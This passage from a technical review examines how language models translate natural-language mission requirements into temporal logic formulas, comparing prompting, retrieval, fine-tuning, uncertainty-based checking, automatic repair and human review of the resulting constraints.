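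Software can also choose the examples for each requirement through retrieval, which searches a store of solved pairs and puts those most similar to the new sentence into the prompt. Andresel and colleagues compared seven versions of their LTL translator on four small models. The versions that combined grammar-restricted output with retrieved examples tended to improve semantic accuracy the most, and the gains were largest for the models with the least knowledge of LTL.

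*Bridging the Gap* found that retrieving the stored question closest in wording often returned a database query with a quite different structure from the correct one. Replacing the specifics with placeholders before searching gave examples whose queries differed from the correct one in only one clause. The same problem could arise with mission rules. For "stay 50 m from the school until the last bus has left", a search by wording might return "stay 50 m from the school at all times". A more useful example would be "do not enter the depot until the gate is open", which shares few words with the request but has the right logic.

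Fang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Transformation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic Using LLMs*, combined retrieval with fine-tuning in a system called KGST. A fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters drafts an STL formula, software retrieves the five most similar pairs, and GPT-4 uses these pairs to revise the draft. KGST matched 55.9% of the reference formulas, compared with 47.3% for GPT-4 alone. Removing either the fine-tuned draft or the retrieved pairs lowered the score.

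Evidence about the order of examples comes from outside translation. *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases* (2025) lists several known biases, including tendencies to favour answers near the end of the prompt and the most frequent answer. If four of five examples begin with `G`, or if the last one does, a model might be more inclined to write `G` where the operator meant `F`. The studies of mission rules discussed here did not measure this effect.

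### Copied numbers and copied shapes

An example might also cause errors if the translator copies a number from it, such as the road distance in the ProMis example program. It is not yet known whether translators do this, or how often.

Researchers have measured copying in simpler tasks. In *From Copying to Composition*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) built prompts in which a nearby example suggested one answer and the rule running through the prompt implied another. Of 17 models, about a third preferred the copied answer, a few were undecided, and the rest preferred the answer that followed the rule. Preferring the rule was associated with higher accuracy. The result makes it plausible that models, especially weaker ones, would copy thresholds from prompt examples, but a requirement that states "50 m" outright gives a model much clearer guidance than an abstract puzzle does.

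A model could copy the shape of a formula as well. When Fang and colleagues used GPT-4 to write new training pairs, they noticed that the pairs tended to mimic the examples in the prompt, so they picked five dissimilar examples to increase variety. Imitation is easier when a model invents requirements, as GPT-4 did there, than when it translates them. Still, the examples in a translation prompt deserve a careful check. For instance, the faulty example in Bayat and colleagues' prompt lacks an outer `G`, and a model could learn to omit it.

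Developers can check for copied numbers with little effort by changing 30 to 70 in the example, translating the same sentences again, and inspecting every formula that changes. If a formula contains 70 and its sentence doesn't, the number probably came from the example.

### What remains wrong with two examples

Newcomb and Ochoa gave six models 15 requirements from real software documents, with two examples in the prompt. Each model translated each requirement five times in separate sessions, and the researchers judged all 450 formulas by hand. The study shows which errors remain when the prompt includes examples, but it cannot show what the examples added because the researchers did not run the models without them.

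Only two formulas had a syntax error that counted against them, but formatting was less consistent. Only GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 always used the plain-text operators the prompt asked for, while the other models sometimes wrote `→` instead of `->`. Claude put its propositions in a table, although the examples used a list.

Most of the errors concerned meaning. The share of correct formulas ranged from 63% for GPT 5-mini to 83% for GPT 5.2. Two requirements accounted for about 40% of the wrong formulas: the rule that only the person who starts a call may talk, which the models got right 27% of the time, and the rule about manual override, which they got right 17% of the time. Both depend on an exception or a contrast between roles, though neither is long or technical.

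The paper also reports the chance that at least one of several attempts is correct. If $c$ of $n$ formulas are correct, the chance that a random selection of $k$ contains a correct one is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

If two of five formulas are correct, pass@1 is 0.4 but pass@3 is 0.9, because only one of the ten ways to choose three formulas misses both correct ones. Most of the models reached a pass@5 of 0.93. But someone still has to recognise the correct formula among the five, which an operator who doesn't read LTL can't do. Newcomb and Ochoa therefore consider pass@1 the most relevant score for industry.

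### Fine-tuning small models

Ordinary supervised fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights so that, given a requirement, each next token of the reference formula becomes more probable. Ping and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B this way on 20,000 requirement-formula pairs from an existing dataset and tested it on another 4,000. They counted a formula as correct only if it matched the reference exactly after standardising the notation.

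| Version of Qwen2.5-0.5B | Exact matches |
|---|---|
| Prompt only | 45.2% |
| Fine-tuned on requirements and formulas | 93.3% |
| Fine-tuned with reasoning traces, then reinforcement learning | 98.0% |

Reasoning traces are written steps from the sentence to the formula, such as picking out the conditions, time limits and operators. DeepSeek-V3.1, a much larger model, wrote these traces after seeing both the sentence and the correct formula. Accuracy in the last row is 4.7 points higher than in the second, although the paper's text gives the gain as 5.8. On 4,000 test pairs, the 4.7-point gain means about 80 wrong formulas instead of 268.

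In reinforcement learning, the small model writes several answers to the same requirement and a program gives each a reward $R_i$. Training then makes an answer more or less probable according to

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

If four answers earn 4, 2, 2 and 0 points, their values are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The model becomes more likely to write the first answer and less likely to write the last.

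Ping and colleagues reward the model during training for presenting its reasoning in the required format, for the length of that reasoning up to a limit, for valid grammar, and for overlap with the reference formula, measured by BLEU. A formula with 5 in place of 50 can still earn much of the overlap reward because nearly all of it matches the reference, while an equivalent formula in a different form may earn less. The reward therefore encourages formulas that look like the reference, which matters more for an exact-match score than for whether a drone carries out the intended mission.

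The test also seems fairly easy, since a fine-tuned T5 model with 220 million parameters scored 93.1% and a fine-tuned Llama 2 with 13 billion scored 94.8%. Ping and colleagues did not test a leading general-purpose model with a good prompt, so their results show how much training helps a small model but not whether a drone company would do better by prompting a large one.

Schön and colleagues compared prompting with fine-tuning for LTL, using the robot instructions, unseen formula shapes and mine-rover commands described earlier. They gave the prompted models rules and examples, but gave the fine-tuned language models only the instruction and the available propositions.

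| Translator | Robot instructions | Unseen shapes | Rover commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, prompted | 14.7% | 2.7% | 1.5% |
| Best prompted local model on each test | 57.5% | 38.0% | 33.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, fine-tuned | 80.1% | 52.2% | 83.6% |
| Multiple-choice translator, fine-tuned | 80.0% | 66.3% | 95.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, prompted | 91.0% | 74.0% | 97.2% |

Qwen2.5-1.5B was the best of the five fine-tuned language models. A fine-tuned model with twice as many parameters did slightly worse on all three tests. Fine-tuning also beat every prompted local model, including some with 9 billion parameters. But Qwen2.5-1.5B got almost six times as many rover commands wrong as Claude Opus 5.5.

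The multiple-choice translator, which answers fixed questions instead of writing text, came much closer on the rover, partly because its developers knew the eleven families of commands and wrote the questions to cover them.

Training data made a large difference on the unseen shapes. When Schön and colleagues trained the multiple-choice translator only on the benchmark's 4,680 training sentences, it scored 44.1%, and nearly all the errors they analysed had the wrong arrangement of operators. The score rose to 66.3% when they added 16,000 sentences generated by rules and 7,488 paraphrases by Claude Opus 5.5. Training data from a large cloud model can thus help improve a small onboard translator that never contacts that model in use.

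The fine-tuned model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, had more trouble with new wording than with new logic. It scored 94.6% on unparaphrased rover commands for new formulas and 93.6% on commands that combined requirements in ways absent from its training, but only 83.6% on the paraphrased commands, which are closest to what an operator would type. A developer who tests a fine-tuned translator on sentences from the same generator as the training data will probably overestimate how well it serves operators.

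### ReasonSTL and the larger models

Ye and colleagues compared a fine-tuned model with large prompted models on thresholds, units and time limits. They made the fine-tuned model, ReasonSTL, by training Qwen3-4B (4 billion parameters) on pairs from STL-Bench. STL-Bench is their collection of requirements that often need a calculation. They gave the large models few-shot prompts with formatting instructions.

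| Model | Strict match, English | Accepted by people, English | Hand-written requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReasonSTL | 51% | 53% | 54% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 31% | 50% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 26% | 53% | 53% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22% | Not reported | Not reported |

ReasonSTL was far ahead under strict matching. When people judged whether 100 formulas from each model preserved the meaning, ReasonSTL tied with Claude and led DeepSeek by three formulas, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In Chinese, the three models scored 51%, 51% and 49%.

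The most likely explanation is that ReasonSTL learned the answer key's conventions in training. Its thousands of training pairs followed the key's names and its treatment of verbs such as "surges past", whereas Claude had only the prompt. Learning these conventions is an advantage with a planner that has a fixed vocabulary, but it is not evidence that the small model understood more of the requirements.

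Results on the hand-written requirements, which did not come from the benchmark's templates, support this interpretation. ReasonSTL's lead over Claude shrank from 25 points to 1 on these requirements.

The group also trained a version of the model on the older DeepSTL dataset, whose formulas come from random templates. Its output matched 81.4% of the reference formulas, compared with 66.0% for Claude Opus 4.7. Nobody reported human judgements for that test, so it is unknown how much of the 15-point lead reflects better translation of meaning.

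Ye and colleagues also tested which parts of the training mattered. Without this training, Qwen3-4B scored 7% in English. Supervised fine-tuning alone raised the score to 20%, and reinforcement learning alone raised it to 41%. Reinforcement learning with written reasoning and the four calculation programs reached 50%, and a short round of supervised fine-tuning beforehand brought it to 51% in fewer steps.

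Supervised fine-tuning helped far less here than in Ping and colleagues' test, where it produced a score of 93.3%. Formulas that need unit conversions are harder to learn by imitation. The reward was also stricter than BLEU, since a completely correct formula earns a full point for content and anything less earns at most 0.3. Correct intermediate steps earn only half credit if the final formula is wrong, which discourages plausible reasoning that ends in a bad constraint.

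Aruta, Improta and colleagues (2026), in *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs*, found a similar tie in another logic, which is used to state what one or more agents can achieve whatever the others do. In one requirement, a drone can ensure that it eventually returns to base, and a rover can do the same. The correct formula has a separate claim for each vehicle. Two experts wrote 1,100 such pairs of requirements and formulas by hand. The best small fine-tuned model scored 0.84 and GPT-5.4 with examples scored 0.86, a difference that was not statistically significant.

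A language model judged the answers in that study, and the choice of judge mattered. Llama-3.3-70B agreed with the human experts most often, while the strongest commercial models rejected too many faithful answers, including some of their own. The result of comparing a fine-tuned model with a prompted one can therefore depend on the judge, just as ReasonSTL's lead disappeared when human judges replaced the matching program.

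### When fine-tuning is worth the effort

The case for fine-tuning is strongest when a vehicle has to translate requirements without a network connection. Small models are nearly useless for this when prompted, but fine-tuning makes some of them usable. On a Raspberry Pi 5, a computer about the size of a bank card, the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B took 6.4 seconds per rover command and the multiple-choice translator took 1.3 seconds.

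A fine-tuned model needs testing on the hardware that will run it. Schön and colleagues found that the same fine-tuned models produced identical formulas on a laptop and a Raspberry Pi for 84% to 99% of the test sentences. The two machines add the same numbers in a different order, which slightly changes the results. When two tokens are almost equally probable, this can change which one the model writes. Overall accuracy differed by at most half a percentage point, but a rule that an engineer had checked on the laptop could be translated differently on the rover.

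Privacy is another good reason to fine-tune a small model and run it locally. Mission requirements can reveal where a company operates or what it guards, and a local model keeps them on the company's own computers. KGST would not keep them private, because its last step sends the requirement to GPT-4. Running a large open-weight model locally also protects privacy, but it requires much more expensive hardware than a 4-billion-parameter model.

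Fine-tuning also suits an organisation with fixed conventions and many similar requirements, but the model learns any mistakes in the training pairs, such as the STL-Bench reference that turned a 5 cm radius into 5 mm. Correcting a prompt example takes a minute, while correcting a convention in a fine-tuned model requires repairing the data and retraining. Training the full version of ReasonSTL took about five days on eight GPUs.

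Fine-tuning has much weaker support as a remedy for semantic errors in the best general models. In Schön and colleagues' tests, the prompted cloud models beat every fine-tuned local translator. In Ye and colleagues' tests, the fine-tuned model's lead disappeared when people judged the formulas by meaning. ReasonSTL still makes errors of scope, such as the misplaced bracket in the antenna rule, and Ye and colleagues consider it a drafting assistant whose formulas need expert review.

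These comparisons put fine-tuning at a disadvantage because they match a small fine-tuned model against a much larger one that was not fine-tuned. In tests of the same model with and without it, fine-tuning raised the score from 45% to 93% in Ping and colleagues' study and from 15% to 80% on the robot instructions. None of these studies ran a fair test, which would involve fine-tuning one copy of a model as strong as Claude Opus 5.5 and giving another copy the best available prompt.

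It is hard to predict from small models how fine-tuning would affect a strong one, because much of the small models' gain may come from learning grammar, names and format, which the strongest models already handle well. Claude Opus 5.5 is less than three points short of a perfect score on the rover commands but 26 points short on the unseen formula shapes, so training a strong model could make a visible difference on the latter. The test would need requirements written by people and a score based on equivalence or human judgement, since strict matching would reward the trained model for learning the answer key's conventions.

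## Tests of translators that check themselves or ask for help

Better examples and training reduce the number of wrong formulas, but they don't show an operator which formulas are wrong. Several groups have therefore changed the steps around the language model. Their systems restrict what the model writes, send error messages back to it, stop when its answers are too uncertain, or loosen mission requirements that no flight can satisfy.

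### Filling in a form instead of writing logic

Ma and colleagues translated 88.4% of their spacecraft requirements correctly with a method in which the model builds a tree instead of writing a formula. The tree has three kinds of parts: scopes state when a rule applies, relations such as "and" or "until" join two clauses, and propositions state single facts. Each proposition has separate fields, including ones for the variable, the comparison sign and the value.

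Suppose a requirement reads "In return mode, the drone shall stay above 30 m until it is over the landing site." The model first picks out the scope, "in return mode". It then splits the rest at "until" and fills in the fields for each fact, such as `altitude`, `>` and `30`. Software checks the tree, for instance that "until" has exactly two branches, and fixed rules then produce the formula:

```
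G (return_mode -> ((altitude > 30) U over_landing_site))
```

The same tree always gives the same brackets, so the model can't misplace one while writing. It can still build the wrong tree.

Ma and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time, using GPT-4o throughout and no human review.

| Version | Correct formulas, out of 112 |
|---|---|
| Full method | 99 |
| No checks on the tree | 95 |
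| No tree | 73 |
| Tree requested in one prompt instead of in stages | 66 |

Asking the model for the whole tree at once worked no better than using no tree, so the gain depended on having the model work through the sentence in stages.

One of the method's fixed rules suits spacecraft software better than drone missions. If the model finds no scope in a sentence, the method puts "always" in front of the formula. Most software requirements must hold at all times, but an operator who types "photograph the bridge" wants one photograph. Unless the model adds "eventually" itself, the formula would require the drone to be photographing the bridge at every moment.

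Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Requirements Formalization*, present ARTEMIS, a system that translates requirements into the restricted English of NASA's FRET tool and has the user choose between possible readings. In one aircraft requirement, exceeding sensor limits "shall latch an autopilot pullup" under certain conditions. A language model divides the sentence into parts and writes several candidates for each. "Exceeding sensor limits" could become "upon limit", which triggers the rule the first time the limit is exceeded, or "whenever limit", which triggers it every time. The pull-up has nine candidates, including "immediately", "at next point" and "eventually".

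The user first confirms that the parts cover the whole sentence. Software then constructs short example behaviours for the user to accept or reject. One might show the pull-up off at first and on from the next moment. Accepting it rules out "immediately", while rejecting it rules out "at next point" and "eventually". ARTEMIS looks for examples that split the remaining candidates as evenly as possible, and here three answers were enough to choose among nine candidates. The examples for this part are easier to judge because they show only the pull-up, without the sensors or the pilot.

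An older tool that compared candidates in pairs could need 31 examples to choose among 32 candidates, whereas halving the candidates with each example takes five. The advantage shrinks when no behaviour fits more than one candidate, because rejecting a behaviour then rules out only one.

Mendoza and colleagues tested ARTEMIS on five collections of requirements from fields such as aeronautics, health care and robotics. Its accuracy was 1.57 times that of earlier tools. That ratio would fit a rise from 40% to 63% or from 60% to 94%, so it doesn't establish how often ARTEMIS was correct. For requirements with more than ten candidates, ARTEMIS reduced validation effort by a factor of 2.52 on average and 10.83 at most.

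The questions can't lead to the correct formula if the model didn't include it among the candidates. Some candidates allow each example and others forbid it, so at least one candidate remains whatever the user answers. The procedure therefore ends with a formula even when all the candidates are wrong. A single mistaken answer can also eliminate the correct candidate.

### Sending error messages back to the model

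LTLGUARD, which Andresel and colleagues built around small language models, sends the model the parser's error message when a formula doesn't parse, and the model tries again. If several formulas contradict each other, LTLGUARD sends the model the conflicting parts.

Andresel and colleagues tested the parser messages on 70 requirements, with and without similar solved examples in the prompt. Each cell of the table gives the figure without parser messages first, then the figure with them.

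| Model | Valid, no examples | Correct, no examples | Valid, with examples | Correct, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 97.1% → 98.5% | 50.0% → 52.8% | 95.7% → 98.5% | 75.7% → 74.2% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 85.7% → 85.7% | 27.1% → 28.5% | 92.8% → 92.8% | 67.1% → 57.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 15.7% → 42.8% | 5.7% → 7.1% | 87.1% → 92.8% | 38.5% → 38.5% |
| Phi-3-mini-4B | 55.7% → 65.7% | 15.7% → 13.0% | 90.0% → 92.8% | 60.0% → 35.7% |

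The messages usually improved the formulas' grammar but did little to correct their meaning. For Mistral-7B without examples, the number of valid formulas rose from 11 to 30, but the number of correct ones rose only from 4 to 5. Nearly all the newly valid formulas were therefore wrong. A parser would have rejected them before, but now they could reach a planner.

The large drop for Phi-3-mini in the last column probably has another cause. Only 7 of its 70 formulas failed to parse without the messages, so correcting those can't explain the loss of 17 correct formulas. Results may vary a lot between runs. If so, the smaller differences in the table mean little.

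The checks in Ma and colleagues' method had a similar effect with a stronger model. They raised the number of valid formulas from 101 to 112 and the number of correct ones from 95 to 99.

A parser's message doesn't show what a sentence means. Andresel and colleagues give the example "Whenever a and b do not hold, c holds eventually", which could refer to moments when both are false or when at least one is false. Formulas for both readings parse. LTLGUARD chose the reading in the answer key when its stored examples included a nearly identical sentence, and the other reading when they didn't. The sentence is one of 36 difficult requirements, on which LTLGUARD's accuracy fell from 75.0% to 50.0% when the group removed stored examples that matched test sentences.

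Messages about contradictions carry a greater risk, because any change that removes the contradiction passes the check, even one that weakens a rule the operator intended. If the operator's own requirements conflict, an automatic correction also hides a conflict that only the operator can resolve. Andresel and colleagues tested whether LTLGUARD detects conflicts, but not how often the model resolves them correctly.

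### Asking for help when several answers remain plausible

Help from a person can make translations much more accurate. In nl2spec, an earlier tool, users correct the translations of parts of a sentence. On the same 36 difficult requirements, these corrections raised the accuracy of Codex, an old OpenAI model, from 58.3% to 86.1%. With GPT-3.5 the gain was smaller, from 47.2% to 58.3%. But nl2spec can't detect when it needs help, so a user has to take part in every translation.

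Sundarsingh and colleagues designed ConformalNL2LTL to ask only when its answers are uncertain. It builds an LTL formula one piece at a time, where a piece is an operator or a proposition:

1. The program gives GPT-4o the instruction and the unfinished formula, and requests the next piece ten times.
2. It discards answers that break the naming rules and merges answers that appear to be synonyms.
3. It calculates each piece's share of the remaining answers and keeps every piece whose share reaches a cutoff.
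4. If one piece is left, the program adds it to the formula and moves on.
5. If several are left, DeepSeek-V3 goes through the same process, and the program keeps only the pieces on both models' lists.
6. If one piece is left after that, the program uses it. If several are left, the user chooses.

The translation fails if no piece is left or if the user finds that none of the options is right.

For example, a model translating "Pick up the red box and place it in storage" has written `F (` and needs a proposition. Asked five times, it answers `p_red_box` twice, `p_red_package` once, and `p_green_bottle` once, and gives one malformed answer. The program discards the malformed answer and merges the package with the box, which gives the red box a share of 0.75 and the green bottle 0.25. With a cutoff of 0.3, the program would continue with the red box. With a cutoff of 0.2, both would remain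 and it would consult the second model. Merging could itself cause an error in a warehouse that contains both a red box and a red package. The program keeps objects with different numbers separate, but these two have no numbers.

The cutoff comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past cases with known answers to decide how long a list of candidates must be to include the right one with a chosen probability. Sundarsingh and colleagues used 200 requirements with known formulas for this calibration. For each requirement $i$, they calculated

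$$r_i = 1 - \min_{k,\psi} F_i^{\psi}(k)$$

where $F_i^{\psi}(k)$ is the share of model $\psi$'s answers that gave the correct piece at step $k$. The minimum covers every step and both models because one wrong piece can spoil a whole formula. If a correct piece received only 20% of the answers at the worst step, the score is 0.8.

For a target of 95%, the program sorts the 200 scores from lowest to highest and takes the 191st as $\bar q$. The cutoff is $1-\bar q$. A higher target lowers the cutoff, which lengthens the lists and leads to more questions.

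The resulting guarantee is

$$P_{\sigma\sim\mathcal D}(\varphi \equiv \xi) \ge 1-\alpha$$

Here $\xi$ is the requirement, $\varphi$ is the finished formula, and $\alpha$ is the error rate the user is willing to accept, such as 0.05. The symbol $\sigma$ stands for a new requirement together with the robot's list of skills, and $\mathcal D$ is the source of such cases. The guarantee assumes that new requirements come from the same source as the calibration data, and that the user always picks the right piece when it is among the options. The second assumption is hard to meet when the user can't read LTL, since they may have to choose between two LTL operators in a half-written formula.

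The guarantee is also an average over all requirements. If 80 of 100 requirements are routine and 20 have unusual nesting, a translator that gets all the routine ones and 15 of the others right meets a 95% target. An operator whose requirement has unusual nesting would still have a one-in-four chance of getting a wrong formula.

Sundarsingh and colleagues calibrated and tested the system ten times for each target, with 20 test requirements each time. They also tested it on unfamiliar tasks, such as relaying messages and answering people's questions, after calibrating it on delivery and transport tasks.

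| Target | Correct, familiar tasks | Formulas needing user help | Correct, unfamiliar tasks | Formulas needing user help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 94.4% | 0% | 79.5% | 3.5% |
| 97% | 96.8% | 2.5% | 80.5% | 4% |
| 99% | 99.2% | 4% | 84.5% | 6% |

On familiar tasks, the system came close to its targets and rarely asked for help. The second model was the main reason it asked so rarely. Removing that model hardly changed accuracy, but raised the share of formulas needing help at the 99% target from 4% to 36.5%.

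Without help from a second model or a user, GPT-4o's most frequent answers gave correct formulas for 87.4% of a separate sample. Claude Opus 5.5 later scored 91.0% on robot instructions from the same group's data. Even allowing for differences between the tests, the results suggest that asking a few well-chosen questions can help more than using a newer model.

On unfamiliar tasks, the protection largely failed. At the 99% target, 15.5% of the formulas were wrong, but the system asked for help with only 6%. In most failures, the right piece was missing from one or both models' lists. An operator who uses the translator for a new kind of mission would therefore get only slightly more requests for help, even though the error rate had risen sharply.

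Ambiguous wording can also weaken the guarantee. In one instruction, a robot must avoid a region until it reaches a certain street "while delivering" a pass from a house to an office. The delivery could start at any time or only at the street, depending on the meaning of "while". Sundarsingh and colleagues chose the first reading for the reference formula and acknowledge that another user might choose differently. The guarantee holds for the readings of whoever prepared the calibration data, which may differ from the operator's.

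### Withholding a doubtful formula

*SCP-NL2TL* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that either accepts a finished formula or returns nothing. The system needs only the sentence and the translator's output, so it can work with any translator.

The system averages two measures of how suspicious a formula is. For the first, GPT-5.2 translates the formula back into English, and GPT-5.4 rates how well the result matches the original sentence. For the second, the translator runs five times, and software calculates the share of outputs outside the largest group of equivalent formulas.

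In one requirement, two objects must overlap for ten time units, starting at some moment between 12 and 17. The translator wrote

$$F_{[12,17]}\,G_{[20,30]}\,(\text{overlap})$$

The inner window is relative to the moment chosen in the outer one, so this formula puts the start of the overlap between 32 and 37. The inner window should have been [0,10]. GPT-5.4 marked the timing as a mismatch, and the system withheld the formula.

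Wang and colleagues set the limit for acceptance using translations whose correctness they already knew. Their guarantee is

$$P(\text{accepted and wrong}) \le \alpha$$

where the probability covers all requirements, including those for which the system returns nothing. As with ConformalNL2LTL, new requirements must resemble the calibration data.

The limit $\alpha$ applies to wrong accepted formulas as a share of all formulas, so the error rate among accepted formulas can be higher than $\alpha$. With GPT-5.2 translating into STL and $\alpha$ set to 10%, the system accepted 34.7% of the formulas. If wrong accepted formulas reached the full 10% of all formulas, they would make up about 29% of those accepted. That is still better than accepting everything, since between 42% and 55% of all formulas were wrong, depending on their complexity.

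Of 150 of the most complex STL requirements, GPT-5.2 would translate about 83 incorrectly. At the 10% limit, the system would accept about 14 of those wrong formulas. With a more accurate translator, the system rejects fewer formulas at the same limit. When a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model translated requirements into a logic for spatial relations and got about 15% wrong, the system accepted 88.9% of its translations.

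GPT-5.2 got at least half the LTL formulas wrong in every group, and the system accepted none of its LTL translations at the 10% limit. The system accepts nothing whenever the calibration data can't support the guarantee. The translator could then refuse every requirement an operator enters, though a developer can discover this from the calibration data before anyone uses it.

The high error rates are partly due to the benchmark. It gives conflicting reference formulas for 114 instructions, and the software that compares formulas recognises only certain kinds of equivalent rewriting.

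The system also has a filter that compares each new sentence with sentences it already has and sets aside the most unusual ones before translation. In one test, Wang and colleagues calibrated the system on requirements whose formulas had three propositions, then tested it on requirements whose formulas had four or more. The filter reduced the share of requirements with an accepted but wrong formula from 12.3% to 7.6%. When they calibrated on the longer formulas and tested on those with three propositions, the share was 15.1% with and without the filter, because the new sentences didn't look unusual.

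In the same experiment, two of the three groups exceeded the 10% limit even when the test sentences matched the calibration data, at 12.5% and 13.7% before filtering. Part of the excess may arise because the guarantee holds only on average over many possible calibration sets. A company that calibrates its translator once could therefore also exceed the limit.

### When repeated outputs agree

Both systems treat agreement among a model's repeated outputs as a sign that the model is right. But the attempts share the same model, prompt and sentence, so wording that misleads the model can cause the same mistake every time. Five matching formulas are then little better evidence than one. If the model instead erred independently on one attempt in five, all five attempts would be wrong for only one requirement in 3,125.

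In the STL results of Wang and colleagues, 77.8% of translations were wrong when the repeated translations disagreed, and 37.5% were still wrong when they agreed, compared with about 47% overall. Comparing repeated translations therefore gives a useful warning of errors, but it does not independently confirm that a translation is correct.

This also helps explain why ConformalNL2LTL fails on unfamiliar tasks. If GPT-4o gives the same wrong piece ten times, the list has one member and the program continues without asking for help. Calibration accounts for how often this happens only with familiar requirements.

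A different model or a different kind of check provides evidence that is more independent, though not fully so. Wang and colleagues measured how often each check gave a wrong formula a worse score than a correct one. Guessing would get this right 50% of the time. Three ways of having a language model judge the meaning achieved between 63.0% and 63.5%, and averaging them gave only 65.6%, which suggests they tended to miss the same errors. Combining back-translation with repeated sampling reached 70.6%, but among formulas on which all the repeated outputs agreed, back-translation achieved only 60.0%.

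Even two unrelated models read the same sentence, so if it gives a distance without a unit, both may assume the wrong one.

### Loosening a mission that has no solution

Sometimes the solver finds that no flight can satisfy a formula. Ping and colleagues' drone system then tries to repair the formula:

1. The solver isolates a minimal set of conflicting constraints, from which removing any one would end the conflict.
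2. Software traces these constraints back to parts of the formula.
3. A language model receives the operator's sentence, the formula and the conflict. For each part, it chooses whether to relax time, for example with a later deadline, or space, for example with a larger goal area.
4. The optimiser decides how far to relax it, with a penalty for every change.
5. Software writes the new numbers into the formula, and the planner tries again.

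The model never sees obstacles or no-fly zones as options, so the repair can't loosen them.

In a simulated example, a drone had to reach a goal within 20 seconds while avoiding an obstacle directly between the start and the goal. The drone's top speed was 5 m/s and its maximum acceleration was 1 m/s², so from a standing start it could cover at most 87.5 m in 20 seconds, too little for the detour. The model selected the time limit as the requirement to relax, the deadline became 30 seconds, and the planner found a route around the obstacle. This is a single example, and Ping and colleagues report no success rate for repairs.

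The repair changed a requirement that the translator had translated correctly. If the drone was carrying a defibrillator and 20 seconds was a real limit, the operator needed to know that the mission was impossible. In the system as described, the repaired formula goes back to the planner without the operator's approval.

A repair can also hide a mistranslation that the solver's failure would have exposed. Suppose an operator wants a drone to reach a tower 400 m away within 20 minutes, and the translator writes 20 seconds. If the model relaxes time, the optimiser might extend the deadline to about 83 seconds, and the drone would reach the tower without anyone discovering the unit error. If the model relaxes space instead, the goal area might grow until the drone can reach its edge in 20 seconds, while still more than 300 m from the tower.

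Ping and colleagues recognise that a mistranslation can make a mission impossible, which is one reason they give the model the operator's original sentence. But the model can only choose what to relax, so it can't correct a mistranslated number, for example by changing 20 seconds to 1,200.

Locking the safety constraints helps only if the software labels them correctly. The software might label an operator's request to stay 50 m from a school as a preference rather than a safety rule, and a repair could then reduce the distance to 35 m to meet a deadline. Locking also preserves any errors in the translation. If the translator wrote 5 m instead of 50 m, every repaired plan would keep the 5 m. If the translator invented a 120 m ceiling and the software locked it, the repair would loosen the operator's real requirements to satisfy the invented one.

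## Experiments on people who review formal constraints

None of the safeguards described so far catches every error, so the last one is usually a person who reviews and approves the constraint. This review is hard to replace because only the operator knows what the requirement was meant to achieve. But it works only if the operator can tell a wrong constraint from a right one, and experiments suggest that people often can't.

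### Judging whether a constraint guarantees a win

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, tested 62 adults with a game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue team wins if it reaches a flag and brings it home without running into a red player, and the red players never move. Each participant saw a starting position and a set of STL constraints on the blue team's moves, then chose one of three answers:

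- The constraints are valid, because every plan that obeys them wins.
- They are invalid, because no plan can obey them.
- They are invalid, because some plan obeys them and still loses.

Constraints allow a losing plan if they send a player to the flag and home but don't keep that player away from a red player on the route.

After practice questions with feedback, each participant judged 30 cases drawn at random from a set of 60. They earned more for each correct answer. On average they got 13.6 of the 30 right, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the 60 cases were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%.

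Participants leaned towards answering "valid", and were usually right about valid constraints but usually wrong about constraints that allowed a losing plan. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. A drone operator who did this would miss the most dangerous translation errors. For example, a constraint that says 5 m instead of 50 m still allows many good flights, and a reviewer who pictures one of them will approve it.

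Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. Participants were slightly more confident when they were right, but the difference was less than a tenth of a standard deviation. The 13 participants who knew formal methods well were very confident whether they were right or wrong. Participants more familiar with formal methods tended to score higher, but the correlation was weak (0.28), and scores varied widely among those with training.

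The format of the constraints made no detectable difference to accuracy. Participants saw some constraints as raw formulas, some as indented English with every symbol translated, and some as decision trees. They preferred the English version but were not significantly more accurate with it. Complexity had no significant effect either, although participants made slightly more errors on longer constraints. The constraints had between 17 and 49 symbols, so the experiment can't show how accurately people would judge a single short rule such as a minimum distance.

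### Drawing example routes

Having reviewers work out what a constraint allows is one way to make them think harder. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, tested this with 55 adults and a similar game. Each participant judged ten sets of constraints as valid or invalid. One group only gave answers. Two other groups had to draw three winning routes that obeyed the constraints before answering "valid", or one losing route that obeyed them before answering "invalid". For one of these two groups, software rejected any route that broke the constraints.

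| Group | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drawing routes | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drawing routes, with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant, but each group had fewer than 20 people, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. Guessing between two answers gives a score of 50%, so the overall score of 65% doesn't mean these participants did better than those in the earlier study.

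The routes participants drew help explain why drawing made so little difference. Without feedback, 34% of the routes broke the constraints. But drawing routes that obeyed the constraints didn't keep participants from approving faulty ones. When the constraints were invalid, participants who answered wrongly were more likely than those who answered correctly to have drawn routes that obeyed them. Faulty constraints can still allow many winning routes, so drawing three winning routes doesn't show that every allowed route wins.

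One participant took the opposite approach and imagined that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught. This is a better way to review a safety rule, because a single bad route that the rule allows is enough to show it is faulty. Hurley and colleagues suggest that software could search for such routes and show them to the reviewer.

### Misreadings that hide a translator's mistake

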